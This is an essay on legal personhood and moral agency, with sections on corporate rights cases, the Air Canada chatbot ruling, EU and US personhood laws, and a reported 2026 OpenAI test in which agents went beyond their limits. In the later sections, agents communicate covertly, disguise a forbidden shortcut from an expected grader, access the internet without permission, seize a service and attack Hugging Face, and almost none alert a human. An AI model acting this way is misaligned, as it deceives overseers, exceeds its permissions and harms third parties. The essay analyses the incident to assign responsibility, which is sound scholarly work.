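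The orthodox theory of legal personhood gets either infants or animals wrong, depending on what rights protect. If they protect their holders' choices, infants have no rights, yet the law treats infants as persons. Laws against cruelty give animals rights if rights protect their holders' interests, but American courts have consistently refused to call animals persons.

In 2019 the legal scholar Visa Kurki proposed a *bundle theory*, which treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate "incidents", none of which is necessary or sufficient. Some are active, such as being able to make contracts or being liable for harm. Others are passive, such as owning property, not being property, and counting as the victim of a crime. Young children have many of the passive incidents but few of the active ones. A dog has some protection, and an owner can leave it money in a trust, but it has too few incidents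 to be a person.

The law can unjustly impose a person's duties on someone while denying them a person's rights, as American courts did when they convicted enslaved people of crimes. In 1859, as Liebman recounts, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a law against stealing mail, so she could be punished under it. She had the same moral status as Taney, so we can't infer what anyone owes a being from its legal status.

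Kurki's active incidents roughly match what Fourie calls legal agency, the ability to change rights and duties by one's own acts. New Zealand's Whanganui River is a legal person without this ability. It can hold rights, but human representatives have to act for it.

### Eight types of agency

Fourie sorts agents by asking whether their agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight combinations:

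| Type of agency | Example | Fourie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who can sign contracts | Conventional |
| Legal, collective, non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation blamed for atrocities | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | A nation held liable for reparations | Contested |
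| Moral, collective, non-human | A corporation thought to deserve blame | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal, or possibly an AI system | Controversial |
| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system thought to deserve blame | Controversial |

The table makes it easy to ask whether an AI system could have legal agency without assuming that it is a moral agent. Fourie thinks legal agency might be worth considering for systems whose behaviour nobody can trace to a particular human decision. He would have it supplement the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it.

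Fourie's classification of corporations as non-human is open to dispute. He counts a group as human only if we consider it simply as a collection of people. The classification is reasonable for legal agency, since a company's debts are legally separate from its members' debts. For moral agency, it assumes that a corporation can be an agent distinct from its members, which realists accept and individualists deny. Ludwig, who thinks that only individuals act, would not accept that there is a non-human agent to classify.

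The nations in the table are also a problem. A people has no procedure for making decisions, so under List and Pettit's conditions it is an unstructured group, not an agent.

Fourie mentions animals alongside corporations as a conventional case of collective legal agency "in some contexts", but he also calls them the original candidates for the controversial, individual kind. A single dog isn't a collective, though, and a court that grants an animal rights doesn't enable it to change anyone's legal position by what it does. The typology sorts agents, so it has no row for infants or rivers, which are legal persons that can't act in law. It can therefore help with what an AI system might be able to do in law, but not with what anyone might owe it.

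### Whose rights did the companies win?

The history of companies is one test of whether legal standing tends to lead to moral claims. American corporations have long been able to own property and make contracts. By 2014 the Supreme Court had also upheld their claims to political speech and religious exercise.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a non-profit corporation wanted to offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton on video-on-demand before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from spending their general funds on such broadcasts shortly before an election. The Court struck down the ban five to four.

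Justice Kennedy's majority opinion in Citizens United relied partly on the interests of listeners, because what the public can learn from political speech doesn't depend on who the speaker is. It also relied on the rights of members, because the government may not punish citizens for speaking through an association. Neither argument requires the corporation itself to have beliefs.

Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that corporations have no consciences, beliefs or desires. He also asked who is speaking when a business pays for a political advertisement. Customers and employees usually have no say, shareholders may not know about the advertisement, and directors are generally not allowed to spend the company's money on their own opinions. If Stevens is right, the argument from members is weak for a large business, but the argument from listeners is unaffected.

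*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) concerned the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which protects "a person's exercise of religion". One family owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with more than 13,000 employees. The family objected on religious grounds to a rule requiring the company's health plan to cover four methods of contraception. Federal law generally defines "person" to include corporations, and the Court ruled for the company by five to four.

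Justice Alito wrote for the majority that the purpose of extending rights to corporations is to protect the people connected with them, and that a corporation can do nothing apart from those people. Justice Ginsburg replied that people who incorporate a business separate themselves from it and so escape personal responsibility for its debts. She asked why the separation should hold only when it suits those in control.

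Both decisions therefore rested on people and not on the company's own agency. They give no support to the idea that companies acquired moral claims by being agents. They do show that denying group agency is no safeguard against generous corporate rights, since Alito reached his result by insisting that a company is nothing without its people. He then had to choose which people. The owners' beliefs decided the case, although the employees who might lose the cover were also people behind the company. (Alito answered that the government could arrange for them to get it in another way.)

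In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected AT&T's argument that, because a statute counted corporations as persons, an exemption for "personal privacy" must protect its documents. Corporations also can't vote and have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. They have gained rights over time, but each new right has needed its own justification.

Some people nevertheless treat legal status as a sign of moral worth. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, reports that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum felt refusing rights to AI resembled the reasoning of slave owners, though he rejected the comparison. It also quotes Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who thought denying legal personhood to autonomous AI agents would be at best "chauvinistic". That complaint seems to treat legal personhood as more than a means of signing contracts and paying damages.

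### The airline and its chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia about a refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site told him that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page that correctly stated that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied within a week, and spent months asking for the money. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

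Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, noted that the airline didn't explain why. He took the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" (his phrase, not the airline's) responsible for its own actions.

Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that the information was accurate, and it had not done so. Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, which included 650.88 in damages plus interest and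 fees.

If the airline had won on this point, the only change would have been that liability moved from the company that could fix the website to a chatbot that could do nothing about the loss. The chatbot had no money, and anyone who wanted to make it apologise or correct itself would have had to go to Air Canada.

Even if the chatbot had been an agent with beliefs and goals, Air Canada would have needed a further argument to escape liability. Employees are agents in every sense, and companies ordinarily answer for what they tell customers in the course of their work. The decision is a weak test of such arguments, though, because an employee represented the airline, offered no reasons on this point, and appeared before a tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts.

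### Europe's electronic persons

Seven years before *Moffatt*, the European Parliament considered making some machines legally responsible for the harm they cause. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, passed by 396 votes to 123, it asked the European Commission to study options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution did not itself create this status.

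The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, objected within months that the status would weaken the incentive for makers and users to prevent harm. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields signed an open letter against the proposal. They thought it overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that a status modelled on that of human beings would give robots rights such as dignity, while one modelled on that of companies would require people to direct each robot, so the robot would not be the independent actor described in the proposal.

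The letter's first point is less convincing than its second. The law can let a company own property without giving it dignity, so it could do the same for a robot. But a status that required people to direct the robot would add little, because the law could hold those people responsible directly.

The EU did not adopt the proposal. An expert group appointed by the Commission concluded in 2019 that people or existing legal persons could generally be held responsible for harm caused by even fully autonomous technology, and that where they couldn't, new duties for individuals would be better than a new kind of legal person. In October 2020 the Parliament asked for liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 likewise imposes duties on the companies and people who supply or use AI systems, not on the systems themselves.

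### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have gone further and tried to rule out personhood in advance. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in 12 states since 2022, of which four had become law by 1 September 2026:

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
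| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's statutes |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, the environment and other things |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state code |

It is debatable whether all four laws are bans. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) called North Dakota's law a ban. Liebman disagrees, because legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. The original version would also have denied personhood to corporations. Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, works by defining a word, as North Dakota's does. Only Idaho and Utah forbid officials to grant personhood.

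Other proposals have not become law. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but Oklahoma was not among the four states with such laws in September. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would also declare that AI systems are not conscious. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary of *HB 1769*, the state would refuse to recognise legal personhood, consciousness or marriage for AI.

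The sponsors had various reasons. Idaho's and Utah's laws were mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who wanted an AI system to hold office for them. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, appealed to the religious doctrine that only humans bear God's image. AI Humanist's *What is a person?* reports that he also wanted to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence.

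A legislature can decide whether an AI system may own a bank account, because ownership is a legal arrangement, but it can't determine by law whether the system is conscious. Bills that try to settle both questions treat legal personhood as if it required a mind, which the law has never required of companies. The sponsor of Utah's bill described it as identifying personhood with "a human being, and that's it", yet the bill left corporations as legal persons.

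The laws have little effect for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. AI Frontiers notes that the laws mainly stop judges from recognising such rights later. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' role, and the case was still pending in June 2026. The four laws also don't address whether a company, which is a legal person, may be run entirely by AI systems, which are not. The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year limit on such laws, so that legislators would have to reconsider the question.

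### A person with nothing to lose

Supporters of limited legal standing for AI can accept that today's systems have no moral claims on anyone. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that the law recognises companies, trusts and states as actors, though they are not conscious, because this helps people make long-term contracts, keep assets together and settle who is liable. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) mentions a proposed legal entity for an automated driving system, whose behaviour the car's owner may not control and its maker may not be able to predict.

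The best argument is that legal personhood could give AI systems an incentive to obey the law. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers summarises, think that advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. If an AI agent needed money and computing power to pursue its own goals, a court could fine it or cut off its access to computers, which would give it a reason to obey the law even if it felt nothing. This could matter most when a system causes harm even though its developer and user both took proper care, because there is then no human fault to punish.

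The main objection is that a legal person without assets would shield its owners. Suppose the valve maker hands its testing to an AI system, which the state registers as a legal person with $50,000 of its own. Each year the system has a 1 per cent chance of approving a batch that does $10 million of damage. An extra check costing $20,000 a year would remove the risk.

| | The firm is liable | Only the AI system is liable |
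|---|---|---|
| Most that victims can recover | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Expected payout per year | $100,000 | $500 |
| Would the check pay for itself? | Yes | No |

In the first case, the firm saves money by paying for the check, assuming it could afford the damages. In the second, it would save money by skipping the check, and the victims of a bad batch would be left $9.95 million short of full compensation. The registration is enough to cause this, even if nobody believes that the AI system is a moral agent.

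Limited companies create the same temptation, and the law has ways to reduce it. A state could require the AI system to hold more capital or carry insurance. But an insurer that covers a testing system can pay the victims whether or not the system is a person. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* makes a similar point in reply to List, who would allow AI that isn't a moral agent to be used in high-stakes settings only if somebody agrees in advance to answer for its harms. If the AI isn't a person, its corporate developer will most likely hold the money for compensation, which is ordinary corporate responsibility. The paper also argues that it is unfair to make careful developers pay for harms that weren't their fault, and suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI instead.

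So legal personhood would add something only if punishing the AI system itself changed how it behaved. AI Frontiers admits that nobody yet knows when this would work, and that fines deter companies through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. A fine would achieve little if the owner could abandon the fined system and start a new copy. An AI agent that did care about money could use its property rights to build up wealth and power at everyone else's expense.

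Legislators could remove the liability shield that worried Claggett without deciding whether machines are conscious. They could grant an AI system a limited status while keeping its owners and developers fully liable, since, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes, the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. They could also leave AI without any status and provide that a system's independence is no defence for the people who deployed it.

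## AI systems, singly and in groups

Air Canada had to pay whether or not its chatbot was an agent. People who build and supervise AI systems still need to know how far to think of them as agents, because the answer affects what they expect a system to do and what they try to fix when it goes wrong. In the AI industry, "agent" is also a technical term for a running copy of a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. A company can sell a product as an agent in this sense without showing that the product has representations or goals.

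### Beliefs in a machine that predicts text

List thinks we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents in his sense, though he doesn't try to settle whether any of them has free will. We can describe a self-driving car as electricity flowing through chips, as software carrying out calculations, or as something that is trying to reach an address and takes the shape ahead to be a lorry. List argues that the first two descriptions don't make the third wrong. When people ask why a car drove through a junction instead of stopping, an explanation of what it was trying to do and what it failed to register usually suits the question better than a list of calculations.

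Customers and regulators often want AI whose behaviour they can understand, and List thinks this gives designers a reason to build systems with stable goals and representations. So whether future systems pass the explanatory test may depend partly on what people ask engineers to build.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case. Developers train them to predict the next piece of a text. A model may tell one user that a valve is safe and another that it isn't, depending on how each words the question. Critics call such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce statistically likely words without holding any view. List replies with an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a model may predict better if it has an accurate picture of the world, much as someone travelling from Prague to Toronto does better with true beliefs about the route. Levinstein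 and Herrmann call it "largely an empirical matter" whether AI systems have beliefs.

List also cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark looked inside language models for representations of space and time. They found some that persisted when they reworded the prompt, and individual artificial neurons that tracked coordinates. This is good evidence that the models stored a kind of map. But a map is a belief only if it guides what the system does, and a model with a steady view about where cities are may have none about whether the valve is safe. Asking whether a model has a particular belief is therefore more useful than asking whether models have beliefs in general.

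Enactivist philosophers would deny that a language model is an agent even if its answers were perfectly consistent. On their view, an agent has to keep itself in existence. A bacterium that stops finding food dies, so things can go well or badly for it, and its movements serve its own needs. Lewis-Martin's account of group agents has a similar requirement. List quotes Farnsworth's related claim that today's robots lack free will mainly because none of them is a "Kantian whole", roughly a thing whose parts exist for and by means of one another. A language model doesn't have to succeed at anything to keep existing, because its file stays on a server regardless. Companies do better by this standard, because a company that never earns money eventually closes.

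An enactivist can accept every prediction we make from a system's goals and deny only that the goals are really its own. Watching the system won't settle whether they are, and the enactivist view doesn't help us predict its behavior any better. The same is true of Velasquez's claim that companies have only "as-if" beliefs.

### A false belief shared by hundreds of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a test of how well its models could attack software. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Some agents found a way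 to leave one another messages through a shared internal service, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these were looking for information about how OpenAI would mark their work.

The agents found a forbidden shortcut to the answers within hours of starting the main message board. OpenAI's software didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so any agent could have used the shortcut and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to disguise it. They had read a research paper about the test and, according to METR, had come to believe that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated.

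This belief makes a good test case because it was false, so the agents' picture of the marking system can explain the days of effort in a way the real system can't. The belief also seems to meet List's two conditions for a difference-making cause: without it, the agents would presumably have handed in their answers, and it led agents with many different tasks to hold back. It was also much more stable than we would expect if the parrot objection were right.

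The agents' beliefs weren't very consistent, though. They tried to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a marker with the full record could also have read. METR isn't sure why. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) treats it only as a record of the reasons agents gave. In this case, the agents' actions over several days suggest the same belief as their written reasoning.

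If something here was an agent, it could have been the stored model, one running copy of it, a copy together with its tools and notes, or OpenAI. List thinks free will would belong to the whole system that makes choices, not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. This rules out the hardware, and the incident helps us choose among the other candidates. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model, but each knew only what it had found or read. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board, and about ten hours later a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget asked it for its notes. If beliefs belonged to the stored model, its copies would have had no information to exchange.

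When an agent's computer reset, the agent lost its recent memory, but the messages it had left on the board were still there. The best candidate for a single agent is therefore a running copy together with its tools and notes. Engineers would still have to work on the stored model to change a tendency that all its copies share, such as their readiness to help one another. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, while the agents were pursuing something else, so if the company is an agent, it is a separate one.

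### Organisations compared with machines

Toni Erskine thinks we need to understand how organisations differ from people before we can decide what machines are. To her, a moral agent is one that can deliberate, reflect on the likely results of its actions, and act on its conclusions. Most adults are flesh-and-blood moral agents, and states and other formal organisations can be institutional ones. Synthetic moral agents would be machines with these abilities, but she thinks none exists yet, and that a chatbot or an armed robot sentry is a tool of the people and states that use it.

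Erskine accuses scholars of international relations of blurring the difference between people and states. They have often modelled the state on an imaginary individual who is independent, undivided and perfectly rational, which describes neither people nor states well. Even Alexander Wendt, who defended the agency of states at length, worried that a state without collective consciousness would be an impoverished kind of person. Many of these scholars assume that states can deliberate and choose, but ignore the implication that states can therefore have duties and deserve blame.

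People can make the same mistake about AI. They may assume that a synthetic moral agent would have to resemble a human being, or that existing machines already are moral agents. Erskine thinks either assumption can lead people to misplace responsibility in war. An officer who believes an automated sentry makes its own decisions may not ask whether he should have switched it on.

In some ways, organisations are a better model for AI than individuals are. Neither a company nor a chatbot has a body that can be hurt, and people can redesign both. But they also differ in four ways, which don't all matter equally. Companies have human members and usually some assets, while AI systems get their goals from a designer and may be unable to reform when someone criticises them.

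As Hormio points out, a company's members can understand why a crushed spine is a serious matter. An AI system has no such members, but it may still be able to recognise moral reasons, because models learn from human writing. During the incident, one agent asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Redwood Research also describes an agent that refused to join the attack because it judged it to be malicious. But such cases were rare. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One of these noted that its own task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. A moral agent has to act on its moral judgements, and these agents seldom did. A firm can fail in the same way if its ethics review has no power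 to stop a batch, but unlike an AI system, it can put someone who cares in charge.

The difference in assets matters less. The valve maker can compensate its customers because the law allows it to own things, and an AI system can't because the law doesn't. A shell company may also have nothing to pay with. Victims can therefore use this difference to decide whom to sue, but not to determine what kind of agent they are dealing with.

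Having goals set by a designer is also not unique to AI systems, because founders and owners set the goals of companies. And nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They arrived at that goal while working on tasks OpenAI had given them, much as sales targets can lead a firm's staff to commit fraud that no director wanted.

A bigger difference is how alike the agents were. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public offices work well partly because officials have different moral outlooks. One questions an instruction that others would follow, and another reports wrongdoing. Copies of a single model differ much less in outlook. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly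 joined in. Redwood Research found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. People also follow their colleagues into wrongdoing, but there is usually more dissent in an organisation with hundreds of members.

As for reform, Schmitz and Bryson argue that moral agents must respond to penalties reliably and over the long term. AI systems don't meet this condition, because someone can design a system to avoid penalties and later switch off that response or delete the memory of the penalty. They see no more point in calling the removal of faulty software "punishment" than in saying we hold flies responsible when we swat them.

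The agents responded to one another's complaints. Some apologised to the board after setting off false alarms. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who had written a message. These reforms helped the agents work together but did nothing for Hugging Face. Once an agent stopped running, its lessons survived only in its notes, unless OpenAI trained them into a later model. A company may refuse to learn a lesson, but if it does learn one, it can keep it for decades through its rules and staff.

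Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only human beings should count as moral agents. Their argument against machines would also exclude companies, since owners can rewrite a company's rules and the company fears nothing. People who think companies can deserve blame need a weaker condition, such as being able to change one's conduct in response to criticism and stick to the change. Well-run companies meet this condition. An AI system might meet it during a single run, but it can't yet carry the change over to later runs without its developer's help.

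### Committees and offices with AI members

List and Pettit's conditions for group agency don't require every member to be human. Suppose software takes C's seat on the safety committee and votes as C did, so that under the premise-based procedure the committee again installs the device. If the device fails and injures someone, the committee is still the body that decided. A has to answer for her judgement that the device worked, and whoever gave the software a vote has to answer for whether it was fit to have one. The software's presence excuses none of them, but one fewer person can explain how the committee reached its view.

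Public offices have long separated carrying out a decision from answering for it. Max Weber's ideal official carries out an order as though he agreed with it. In return, as Schmitz and Bryson explain, he bears little personal blame as long as he keeps to the rules, because responsibility passes up to elected politicians. They think AI systems can fit into such an office as its "muscles, sinews, and ligaments", which extend what people can do without becoming answerable themselves. They propose three rules:

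- Keep clear and fair lines of human accountability.
- Make sure that people who work with an AI system can check that it is working correctly.
- Introduce AI only where it doesn't make the office worse at carrying out the law faithfully or at providing long-term stability.

The second rule doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. If a system marks the points on which two documents disagree, a clerk can check its work by reading both. But suppose the valve maker has an AI system assess 1,000 test reports a day and asks one inspector to approve them all. In an eight-hour shift she has less than half a minute for each report, so her signature proves very little. Elish, whom Schmitz and Bryson cite, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over. In such cases, blame falls on the wrong person rather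 than shifting from people to a machine.

AI can also change who makes the important choices. Schmitz and Bryson report that when offices introduce computer systems, decisions that many frontline officials used to make tend to pass to a few system designers and data analysts. If investigators interview only the official who signed a letter, they may therefore miss the person who decided what it would say.

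### Machines that learn, and blame that disappears

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a new kind of responsibility gap. We normally hold a maker or user responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so eventually nobody may be able to predict what it will do. If the machine isn't a moral agent, nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.

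The gap is smaller than this argument suggests, because people can foresee a kind of harm without predicting the particular event. A dog's owner can't know which visitor it will bite, but if it has bitten people before, she is responsible for leaving the gate open. Similarly, a hospital may know that its diagnostic software misreads some scans without being able to predict which ones. Matthias's gap arises only when nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm, or when everyone took reasonable precautions against it.

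Schmitz and Bryson use the term *ethics sink* for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have blamed something that can't be a moral agent. Imagine a benefits office that wrongly cuts off a claimant's payments and tells her that the system made an error. If she blames the system, she may never ask who bought the software or why nobody checked its decisions. An ethics sink can be worse than a gap people notice, because it stops them looking for anyone who might be responsible. Schmitz and Bryson insist that AI doesn't make ethics sinks inevitable. The sinks result from choices about how to design the technology and the organisation, such as whether a system keeps records and whether anyone has to review them.

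Blaming a machine can also hide a responsible party when there is no responsibility gap, as it would have done if Air Canada had won its case. The remedy in such cases is just to identify who was responsible. A real gap is harder to deal with, because somebody has to take on a new responsibility.

For high-stakes settings, List would accept either AI that is itself a moral agent or an advance agreement by somebody to answer for it. Michael Da Silva objects to both options in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*. He argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically very difficult to build and regulators have other ways of checking a system's quality. An agreement to accept liability fills the responsibility gap only if it is already fair to make the company or person accepting it answer for the harm. In that case, the principles that make it fair justify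 the liability, and the agreement adds little.

Da Silva is right about blame, since signing a contract can't make a careful hospital guilty of its supplier's mistake. But a contract can settle in advance who pays if someone is hurt.

### Did the message board become a group agent?

The agents on OpenAI's message board could have been many separate agents, a single group agent, or something in between. They had some of the features of a group agent, but the evidence is mixed:

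| Feature | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A common view | Agents pooled their findings and widely shared the belief about the marker | They had no agreed way to settle disputes, for example about why their computers kept resetting |
| A common goal | Hundreds looked for a general way to disguise the shortcut, and some gave up their own tasks to help | Most could expect a success to help with their own tasks too |
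| Organised action | Coordinators assigned work, and agents could post HOLD or VETO to stop an action | Some agents ignored these messages and overwrote one another's work |
| Continuity | Notes, projects and conventions outlasted the agents that began them | Activity fell sharply after many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time |
| A common voice | None | No agent could make a promise on behalf of the rest |

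The best evidence of a group agent is that some members put the group's needs before their own. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task. It wrote, "We should obey collective", but then tried to delay. Another agent urged it to keep its word, and it appears to have run the experiment. Grinbaum takes such exchanges to show that rules the agents had created together came to constrain them as an outside authority would. He compares this to a queue or a market, which exists only through what people do but still constrains each of them. In his view, the result was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". He doesn't think it fully met the usual conditions for group agency, because its membership kept changing and it had no single decision procedure.

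Moen would look at the individual agents first, and their reasons explain much of what happened. Redwood Research had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the marking or access to it, but only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the collective. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't check the results in detail. Most agents could therefore have joined to help with their own tasks once they heard that the attack was working. Even the sacrifices are less surprising given that several of the agents that made them believed they had already ruined their chances of passing.

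Agents can also make promises to each other without forming a group agent, just as two people on a walk can. By Pettit's standard, we would look for commitments made by the group, and there were none. Hugging Face could not have negotiated with the message board, because no agent could guarantee that the others would stop.

Some of the smaller teams are better candidates. In one of them, one agent was in charge of a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent stopped replying, a teammate looked up how the team had dealt with a similar problem before. It then announced a countdown so that others could object, and replaced the file when nobody did. The agent in charge later returned and thanked it. The team had a rule about who could change the file, a precedent for making exceptions, and a way of acting when a member was missing. On the wider board, which was less orderly, one agent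 gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead with it. The 1,200 agents together were perhaps more like a market containing a few small firms than like a single company.

This conclusion is provisional. METR and Redwood Research had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents under study coordinated. Nobody has yet tested, using a criterion like that of Jørgensen and colleagues, whether modeling the board as one agent correctly predicts how it responds to changes.

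Grinbaum also warns that people find it easier to follow a story with a main character. He compares press reports of a "swarm" or a "hive mind" to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to sin together, because their leader is afraid of being punished alone. The agents swore no such oath, and the first message on their main board was a request for help. METR found that the newcomer that took over PHASEONE10841's notes was not a main coordinator of the attack, although it is the obvious candidate for a ringleader because it assigned work to many others.

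### Who should answer for the attack?

By the practical test, ascribing agency to a single AI agent is modestly useful. Treating the agent as having beliefs and goals helps investigators understand why it joined the attack, and helps its developer see which tendencies to change. Engineers might also learn something from the one agent that refused. But an agent that has stopped running can't pay or apologise, so blaming it doesn't help Hugging Face.

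Thinking about the agents as a group changes how developers should test them. METR judges that the board reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents took risks to produce information that only others could use. Someone who tested one copy at a time would miss this. Grinbaum concludes that developers can no longer focus only on making isolated agents safe. Developers can act on this advice without believing that the group is itself an agent, because they only need to know that copies of a model may start working together if they find a way to communicate.

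OpenAI is the only one of the three that can compensate Hugging Face, and it also had warnings. By its own account, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI took it offline, made some changes, and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident-response leaders had not yet realised how important the message board was.

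This resembles the case of the valve maker, whose engineer filed a report that a purchasing manager never opened. Some people at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, but the knowledge didn't reach those who could have acted on it. There is therefore no gap of the kind Matthias described. Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate and escape their restrictions, though perhaps nobody could have predicted that particular attack. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, but adds that this is clearer in hindsight.

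We can't infer from the company's responsibility which individuals deserve blame. The on-call staff may have made a reasonable decision with the information they had. As with the *Herald*, we need to ask who had the job of connecting one warning with the next. OpenAI plans to centralise its response to incidents, which could give somebody that job.

The agents could have become an ethics sink, and some of the language used about them made that more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as taking "misaligned" actions, meaning actions at odds with the goals of their tasks. Grinbaum fears that once people blame a "rogue AI collective", they will look less closely at those who designed and supervised the systems.

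However, much of the reporting in late August looked at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the company's failure to act in its first sentence. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that its security had failed as much as the training meant to give its models the right goals. This is some evidence against Fourie's claim that nobody ascribed the systems' unauthorised actions to the company. Journalists called the agents rogue but still held OpenAI responsible, although we can't tell from a few articles what their readers concluded.

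The independent investigation was narrower. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to study seven questions about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test itself. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned reforms. Outsiders therefore have an independent account of why hundreds of agents joined the attack, but they must rely largely on OpenAI's account of why it resumed testing on 7 July.
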